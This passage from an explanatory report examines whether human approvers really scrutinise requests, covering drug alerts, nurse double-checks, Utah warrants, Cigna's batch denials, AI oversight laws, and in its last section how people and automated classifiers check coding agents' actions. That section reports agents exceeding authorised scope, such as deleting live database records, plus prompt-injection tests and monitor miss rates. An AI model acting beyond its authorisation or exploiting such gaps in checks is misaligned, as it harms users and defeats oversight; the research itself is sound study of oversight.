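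The two hospitals may differ in many ways besides their alerts. A rate of exactly 100% also suggests that the alerts blocked doctors rather than persuaded them. If doctors at the first hospital couldn't go ahead without dropping one of the drugs, the rate is weak evidence that grading the alerts made them more attentive.

A large teaching hospital had much less success with severe alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe from 2019 to 2021, and found that doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Half the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners. Many were false alarms, partly because the software checked for interactions over too long a period and didn't account for facts about the individual patient.

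A severity grade usually describes how much harm a drug interaction would do, but a doctor also needs to know how likely that harm is in a particular patient. Pharmacists who reviewed the overridden alerts recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that the doctors were usually right to override them. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations. These were probably much more informative than the software's warnings, because the pharmacists had looked at the individual case and rarely recommended a change.

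### Blocks that doctors can't click away

Brian Strom and his colleagues tested a stronger measure at two Philadelphia hospitals between August 2006 and February 2007. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the hospitals' standard practice or to a new alert that nearly blocked orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs set off 342 alerts.

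Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the near-blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. But the alerts also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. No patient was harmed, but the university's review board stopped the trial early.

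The blocked group had 194 alerts. Clinicians gave up 111 of the orders that triggered them, whereas at the other group's rate they would have given up about 26. The block therefore prevented about 85 orders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 orders prevented. It was worthwhile only if more than about one in 21 of those orders would have done as much harm as a delay. The trial didn't measure that, and with only four delays, the ratio is a rough estimate.

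The trial is also weak evidence about scrutiny. It counted a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, but a clinician could give up on the order without thinking about the patient. A block replaces the approver's judgement with that of whoever wrote the rule. That may be sensible for a drug combination that is almost never right, but the hospital then needs a fast way to handle exceptions.

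Requiring doctors to answer an alert is not enough to change what they do. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert that doctors had to answer before continuing. The alert, which concerned warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, did no better than an ordinary commercial one. The two trials involved different drugs, but together they suggest that an extra click achieves much less than a real obstacle.

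### Reasons that colleagues can read

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics can't cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large trial, argued that more education would achieve little if doctors already knew the guidelines. The researchers instead tested three ways of influencing doctors when they prescribed or afterwards: suggesting other treatments, requiring a written reason for prescribing antibiotics, and sending emails that compared each doctor's prescribing with that of their best-performing peers.

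*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how the written reason worked in a pilot study. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic against the guidelines, she saw a message with a summary of them and a box for her reason. The message included a warning that colleagues would be able to read her answer in the patient's record. If she left the box empty, the record would show that she had given no justification. She didn't have to write anything if she cancelled the order, so cancelling was the easiest option.

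Meeker and colleagues (2016) reported the results of the large trial, which covered 47 medical practices. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from about 23% of visits to 5% in practices that required written reasons, and from 24% to 13% in practices that used none of the three measures. Requiring written reasons therefore accounted for about seven percentage points of the 18-point fall. Peer comparison had an effect of about five points, and the effect of suggesting alternatives could have been due to chance.

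The pilot had been less encouraging. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but that none of the three measures was significantly linked to the fall. All the doctors had completed an educational module and knew they were in a study, and either might have affected their prescribing. The pilot may also have been too small to detect a real benefit. If the measures hadn't been randomly assigned, any of them could have seemed to cut inappropriate prescribing by about four-fifths.

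These results come closer to measuring scrutiny than an override rate does, because the trials counted only prescriptions that the guidelines advised against. A doctor could still avoid the prompt by recording a different diagnosis. The benefit of the written reason also depends on keeping the prompt. Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for a year after the large trial ended and found that inappropriate prescribing rose again where doctors no longer had to give a reason. It rose less in practices that had used peer comparison.

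Researchers have tested peer comparison more often, with mixed results. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reviewed seven randomised trials in which doctors learned how they compared with their colleagues, and four found a benefit. In one of those four, the letter containing the comparison also recommended actions and was signed by a well-known person, so any of the three could have produced the benefit.

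### A second signature

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose or confirms the patient's identity without first hearing her colleague's answer. But the first nurse may instead show her the syringe and ask whether it looks right. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, warns that the record may look the same in both cases. It found that nurses often skipped or shortened the check because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, or a belief that the check was unnecessary.

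*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. If the first nurse was as careful with a partner as without one, the second caught about 29% of the errors that got past her. That is one error prevented for every 1,160 double checks, or about 19 hours of the second nurse's time if each check takes a minute. This could be a good use of time for chemotherapy, where a single mistake can kill, but a poor one for vitamins. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

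Later research hasn't settled whether double-checking reduces errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of omitted doses among double-checked prescriptions, but nurses may have double-checked the prescriptions they were already watching most closely. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checks lead to fewer errors than one. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues and describes double-checking, as nurses carry it out, as ineffective. That conclusion can't be extended to truly independent checks, because most of the studies didn't establish whether nurses had checked independently.

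Even staff who are looking for mistakes may skip most of a double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff took part in a simulation with planted errors and hazards in opioid handling. They correctly dealt with a median of six out of eight, but when they had to double-check the medicine, the median participant completed only one of the seven steps. Fewer than half checked the dose, the step they completed most often.

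### Judges as independent approvers

De Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges in the Utah study approved about 93% of first submissions for search warrants, excluding those that officers withdrew, and usually took only a few minutes. They did so even though nearly all of them had law degrees and, unlike an exporter's empowered official, they didn't work for the people who wanted the approval.

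The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) had earlier reported that one judge took 26 seconds to approve the search of a massage parlour based on a nine-page affidavit, the officer's sworn statement. Court officials replied that a judge might have already read an earlier version of an application, or might be reviewing several with the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both explanations. When they left out resubmissions, the median approval time rose by only three seconds, from 2:50 to 2:53. When they left out affidavits that closely resembled others, it fell to about 2:39. The officials' explanations may account for some very short reviews, but not for the typical one.

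The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with weak or missing grounds. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search without knocking, based on almost 2,700 words of detailed facts that an average reader would need more than eleven minutes to read. Another took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant didn't say whose phone it was, so as written it covered anyone's. These cases show that judges miss obvious faults, but the researchers couldn't calculate how often judges catch them, because they couldn't read the applications that judges had refused.

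An approver needs more than independence to review carefully. The person whose home the police want to search doesn't know about the warrant application, so nobody argues against it. Judges in Utah typically review search warrants during what they call "Signing Week", when they also handle arrest warrants, bail decisions and protective orders. Officers can also avoid stricter judges, and several told the researchers that they held back applications until a more favourable judge came on duty.

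Knowledge may matter as much as independence. After allowing for other differences, judges with law degrees had about 60% lower odds of approving an application than judges without them, and former prosecutors had about 30% lower odds than other judges. De Figueiredo and colleagues had expected former prosecutors to be more lenient. Defending warrants in court might have taught them where warrants fail, but the study can't show that this explains the difference.

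De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that judges audit random samples of one another's decisions and see data on their own reviews. Judges who heard the study's results were shocked that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all of them overestimate how long they spend. A minimum review time would be easier to introduce, but it might only make officers wait longer while the file sat open. None of these proposals has been tried in Utah's warrant system. The state's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained some inaccuracies.

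### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with the earlier ones. A "bad" request is one that should not go ahead in its present form.

| Case | Volume of requests | Share that are bad | Power to refuse | Who gains from a yes | Feedback on errors | Did scrutiny survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical consent | One per operation | No outside standard | Full | Hospital, surgeon and often the patient | Late, if any | Often not |
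| Cookie banners | Dozens a week per user | Depends on the user's wishes | Often hidden | The website | None | Rarely |
| Surgical checklists | One per operation | Unknown | Team can pause | Everyone waiting to start | Monthly audits in Alberta | In some hospitals |
| Code review | 44 changes per developer a month at one company | Unknown | Varies by company | The author | Some, from later bugs | Partly, but less as volume grew |
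| Export licences | About 30,500 a year | Unknown | Strong, but others can overrule | The exporter | Few visits to buyers | Most clearly in disputed cases |
| Utah warrants | About 37 a day in 2019 | Unknown | Full, but officers can resubmit | The police | Little | Partly |
| Drug interaction alerts | 7,098 a year at one hospital | About 1 in 11 in one study | Full | The doctor, who saves time | Little | Unclear |
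| Antibiotics with written reasons | Each order against the guidelines | Most, by the guidelines | Full | The doctor and patients who want a drug | Colleagues can read the reason | Yes, in one large trial |
| Double-checked medicines | Each dose of certain drugs | About 3 in 1,000 after one check | Full | Nurses, who save time | Little | Uncertain |
| Airport baggage | Every bag | Tiny, apart from planted threats | Full | Passengers in a hurry | Immediate for planted threats | Unproven in public data |

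Nearly all these approvers can refuse, including those who rarely look at what they approve, so the power to refuse is probably necessary for scrutiny but clearly isn't enough. In every case, somebody gains time or money from approval, so the table can't show how much this incentive matters. The cookie experiments are better evidence, because they show how much a website can influence people's answers by designing the question to suit itself.

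The most common successful measure was feedback from someone who had examined the approver's work. Alberta's auditors gave hospitals their results every month, peer comparison helped in four of seven trials, and having patients repeat back what they were told lets a doctor correct misunderstandings before the patient signs. Specific guidance also helped in more than one setting. Code reviewers caught far more security flaws when told to look for them, and several surgical programmes that trained teams or adapted the checklist had good results.

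The evidence for other measures is narrower. Support for grading alerts comes mainly from a comparison of two hospitals, and support for blocks comes from a trial that ended early. Visible written reasons worked in one large trial after an inconclusive pilot. The evidence for a browser-level cookie choice is one economic model, and such a choice would mainly save people time rather than make them more careful. No study has shown that a right to refuse without punishment makes empowered officials examine exports more closely.

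Direct evidence that reducing the number of requests protects attention is weaker than one might expect. In the American cookie experiment, people who saw fewer banners made much the same choices as people who saw more. A larger reduction might have helped, as might one in a setting where people cared more about the answer.

Useful features often occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. In Alberta, for example, the audits were part of a surgeon-led programme. If every hospital with audits also had committed surgeons, even a very large sample couldn't show which of the two had improved use of the checklist. The committed surgeons might also have asked for the audits, and their teams might have done well without being audited.

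The table has too few cases to solve this problem. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only ten rows. The rows also use different measures of success. A doctor cancelling an antibiotic, a team reading out a checklist and a judge refusing a warrant all suggest attention, but they can't be compared on a single scale.

The design of the antibiotic trial can separate the effects of measures that are usually introduced together. The researchers assigned each of the three measures to practices at random, independently of the other two, which produced eight combinations. Practices with unusually conscientious managers were therefore as likely to get any one measure as to go without it. The design can also show whether two measures work only in combination, though this is hard to detect with 47 practices, or about six per combination. A health service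 could test checklists in the same way by randomly assigning hospitals to get audits, training, both or neither.

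## What do laws requiring human approval of AI decisions demand?

Laws in Europe and California require a person to take part in some decisions that an AI system makes or recommends, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. They generally call for that person to understand the system and have the power to overrule it. None of the main laws sets a minimum time for a review or requires an organisation to show how many wrong decisions its reviewers catch. An organisation could therefore formally comply even if its reviewers approved most of the system's wrong decisions.

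### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies many of its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

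A company could perhaps meet the EU AI Act's requirement to make overseers aware of over-reliance with a paragraph in the user manual. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers rely on the system too much, and its requirements for what overseers must be able to do apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support might include enough time, but the Act doesn't specify this.

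For most systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A bank could let software decide on loans while an employee watches for anomalies and can stop the system. But with remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

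An explanatory recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows one of these two people to be the person operating the system. It also accepts automatic log entries as a record of both checks, but the log would look much the same whether the two people compared the images carefully or just clicked through. EU or national lawmakers who consider the two-person rule disproportionate can also waive it for police, border and asylum authorities. A false match by one of these authorities could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

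None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also affects what overseers know, because organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and only have to take measures to support their learning.

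### When a human step doesn't count

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for decisions authorised by law and for explicit consent. A company could try to escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision, then claiming that none was based "solely" on automated processing.

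Regulators have tried to close this loophole. They hold that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against the system's recommendation, as Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised it in 2019. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so the lender's sign-off doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The European Commission has since proposed making fully automated decisions easier to use for contracts, but the EU is still negotiating the proposal.

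The ICO's 2019 advice, described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), came closest to addressing how reviewers behave. If reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had assessed its output, their decisions might count as solely automated. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be free to override the system without being penalised. But like any approval rate, the rate of agreement is weak evidence of careless review, because even a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with an accurate system.

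The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may make most such decisions, though the Act restricts those based on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the people affected, and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

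According to the ICO's draft guide to the new law, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. Organisations should also record how the reviewer took part. A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

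The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in but never opened the file.

### California's definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) exempts a decision from its rules on automated decisions if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Businesses must comply with the rules from January 2027.

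An earlier CPPA draft also covered people who used a score as a "key factor" in their own decisions. The final version dropped this, so an employer can rely mainly on a score and stay outside the rules if its reviewer meets the test.

In both Britain and California, human review frees an organisation from other duties. A British employer whose managers are meaningfully involved in a decision needn't provide the Act's safeguards for automated decisions, and a Californian employer that uses human review needn't offer the notices and opt-outs the rules otherwise require. Employers in both places therefore have a reason to describe their reviews as more thorough than they are.

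The table compares these tests with SB 1120, a 2024 California law on health insurance.

| Law | Knowledge | Time | Power to refuse | Proof of a catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Able to understand the system's limits | No minimum | Yes | No |
| GDPR, Article 22, as regulators read it | Competent to disagree | No minimum | Yes | No |
| UK law, with the ICO's draft guidance | Trained in the system's logic and limits | No minimum, but before the decision takes effect | Yes | No, but a record of human involvement |
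| California privacy rules | Knows how to interpret the output | No minimum | Yes | No |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | No minimum | Yes | No |

These tests would exclude a junior clerk who doesn't understand the system or isn't allowed to overrule it. They would do less about approvers like Utah's judges, who were qualified and free to refuse but often approved warrants faster than anyone could read them.

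### Cigna's batches of denials

In March 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. A system called PXDX checked each test or treatment against the diagnoses Cigna would cover it for. If they didn't match, the system proposed a denial, and doctors could sign denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

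Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PXDX as a simple sorting tool, not AI, that helped it pay doctors faster for common and fairly cheap procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care.

Cigna's reply is relevant to how much harm the denials did, but it doesn't show that the doctors examined the claims. A patient who has already had a test may still have to pay for it. A doctor couldn't have judged a patient's condition in 1.2 seconds, and the doctor's signature added nothing if the codes alone could settle the claim. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so a low number of appeals wouldn't show that the denials were correct.

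SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, forbids software from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make those decisions after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may still approve care on its own, which leaves clinicians more time for the decisions most likely to hurt patients.

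California already required a clinician to make such denials, so the law's more important addition is its list of what the clinician must consider. That list should rule out signing a batch of denials based on codes alone. Insurers must also periodically review how well their software performs, but they don't have to measure how many wrong denials their clinicians catch. A regulator would probably need review times or a sample of files to find a clinician who was still signing without reading the files.

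### Job applicants with low scores

In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of British organisations that use AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight.

The ICO studied recruitment at 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that employers were using recruitment software to make solely automated decisions, although most thought it only supported decisions because managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. In one case study, the software marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the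 red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

This manager had the training and authority the laws require, but little reason to use them on candidates marked red. An employer with plenty of good green candidates loses little by missing a good red one, while the rejected applicant may lose a job. Reading the green files more carefully wouldn't catch these mistakes, because the wrongly rejected candidates are marked red. The employer could measure the problem by giving a few strong applications low scores and counting how many the manager accepted anyway, but the ICO's draft guidance doesn't include such a test.

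### Experiments with biased advice

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2024) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

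About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" system that did not use either. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and the professionals sometimes overrode its advice to suit their own prejudices. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

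The researchers had warned one group that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and told the other that relying on the fair system would prevent it. Both groups followed the advice equally often, so the kind of awareness Article 14 requires may not be enough.

But the professionals followed the AI's advice in only 55% of cases, Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference summary, and tossing a coin between two applicants would match the advice about half the time. Some may also have followed the generic system because they earned more for picking strong applicants and it seemed better at finding them. On hiring, it was 91% accurate and the fair system 85%, though the researchers didn't test either on a separate set of applicants. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.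 They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

Bias of this kind is hard to catch one case at a time, because a reviewer who sees one pair of applicants can usually find a respectable reason for either choice. An auditor who compared outcomes across hundreds of decisions would have a better chance of noticing a preference for men.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), a newer American experiment, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. In the study, 528 people recruited online screened job applicants with a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. The candidates were similarly qualified, so participants had little else to guide them. Professional recruiters who faced the consequences of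 their choices might have been more critical.

Other evidence suggests that people don't defer to machines more than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In an earlier study, 904 people had followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, but the civil servants did not. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, a real and recent failure may do more to keep reviewers careful than a general warning, although the study had no comparison group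 that hadn't heard of the scandal.

### Do oversight rules do more harm than good?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that the policies rely on people to catch and correct algorithms' mistakes, which people generally can't do. In many experiments, people failed to recognise when an algorithm was wrong, and their corrections often made its predictions worse.

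Green thinks the rules can also do harm. A government can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and so adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. If the system then hurts someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the caseworker who approved its advice. Green would require agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead. This proposal comes closer to requiring proof of a catch rate than any law in the table.

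There is also a case for keeping the rules. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) reviews arguments that human oversight can reduce bias and error in AI systems and make particular people accountable for the results. The audit of Michigan's fraud accusations suggests, but doesn't prove, that even a poor reviewer may be better than none.

Whether the rule helps depends on what an organisation would do without it. If the organisation would abandon a flawed algorithm without a reviewer to make it look acceptable, the rule does harm. If it would use the algorithm anyway, a reviewer might catch some errors. Britain now lets most organisations use algorithms without human approval of each decision, as long as people can contest the decision and get a human to intervene. That protects only those who ask, and if Cigna's estimate is any guide, most won't. But someone who reviews only contested decisions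 probably sees a higher proportion of bad ones, and hears from a person with a strong reason to point out what went wrong.

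## How well do people check the actions of AI agents?

Many products ask the user for approval before an AI agent takes a risky step, such as deleting files, sending messages or changing a live system. In one test, 1,053 people refused about one in seven clearly dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked about nine in ten. People did much better in a smaller study that described the agent's actions in plain language. When users hadn't said what the agent was allowed to touch, automated checks did much worse.

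### What a permission prompt shows

A coding agent's permission prompt typically shows the command the agent wants to run. Some prompts also let the user skip approval for similar commands in the future. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user isn't shown what the command will do to her files.

In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code that would check whether the file existed, replace the word and search for the result. A programmer could work out what the code did, but clicking "yes" takes much less time.

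Short commands can be even harder to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. That code might install a library or delete a folder, and a user can't tell which without opening the file. The same command can also be harmless in one folder and destructive in another.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired the 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and reported the results in August 2026. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

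Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate model, instead of a person, allows or blocks an agent's actions. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
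| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed (6 of 116) and nearly 15% of those it caught. If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone.

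Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly refused less often and were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, that could explain part of the drop.

Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can only guess the testers' sensitivity. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their sensitivity was about 0.8, close to the 0.7 of the careless approver in the earlier example of 1,000 requests.

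The testers also had little reason to be careful. A bad command couldn't destroy their own work or embarrass them in front of colleagues, and some may have realised that nothing in a test environment mattered. Programmers protecting a real project might do better. But knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful.

Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want a good result, since it says business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Someone else might have picked commands that were harder for the check or easier for people. These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the catch rate of programmers in general, but they are a less convincing explanation for the whole gap, because people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the check.

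### A simulated day in plain language

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a much higher catch rate among people who didn't work in software. The 113 American participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day, dealing with matters such as email and a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them.

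Participants who had to decide on every action refused 60% of the seven unauthorised actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. This gives a sensitivity of about 1.8, well above the rough estimate for Anthropic's testers.

Several differences could explain the better result. The prompts described each action in ordinary words, including the amount or recipient, so participants didn't have to interpret code. Unauthorised actions were also common, at seven in 18, and participants had little time to get bored, since they took an average of 142 seconds to make all their decisions.

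The faults also differed in kind. Only 12% of participants refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would welcome the call even though they hadn't asked for it, so approving it isn't necessarily a lapse of attention.

A second group saw fewer prompts because a model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions. Seven of their ten remaining prompts were for unauthorised actions, yet they refused only 54% of these. The low-prevalence effect would predict that this group would do better than the first, because unauthorised actions made up a larger share of its prompts.

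The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could always allow the action, never allow it or have the assistant ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of unauthorised actions. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

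### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is probably true, since plans are written mostly in ordinary language and appear far less often than permission prompts. But we can't tell from these rates how much more closely people examine plans, because nobody knows what share of the commands or plans should have been rejected.

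A user may also reject a sound plan because she prefers another method, wants to add a feature or has changed her mind after seeing her idea written down. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced programmers, and found that they worked out plans with their agents over several rounds, which makes rejecting a draft an ordinary part of planning. Preferences matter less for permission prompts, because a developer seldom cares, for example, which command lists the files in a folder.

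Even a careful reading of a plan doesn't show whether the agent followed it. When the developers reviewed an agent's finished work, many treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, so they would miss any step that departed from it.

The 97% also excludes every action that users had already opted out of being asked about. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

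### How reliable is the automated check?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check and a test of it on real cases. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. A fast first stage allows actions that look safe, and a slower second stage reasons about the rest.

The test used 52 actions from Anthropic employees' own sessions in which the agent had tried to do more than the employee had authorised. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In a separate sample of 10,000 ordinary actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%.

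In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the change's history. Some of the 52 cases were in the test because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch such actions, possibly including some that the check would have allowed. Anthropic warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review where mistakes would have very serious consequences.

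Anthropic looked at sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

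This comparison counts only sessions that the safety systems flagged, so a difference in flagging could produce the gap even if the two modes were equally dangerous. For example, if users ran equal numbers of sessions in each mode and 63 in each did serious harm, flagging 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones would give shares of 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures are consistent with the claim that the check is safer, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

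Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with no check, so the test is almost no evidence of what the check adds. Results for an OpenAI model are better evidence that such checks can help. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time without OpenAI's check and 6% with it. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation that it resists hidden instructions.

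An independent test of mistakes, rather than attacks, had less favourable results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. They recorded what each product's check did when its agent tried to exceed what the task allowed.

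| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
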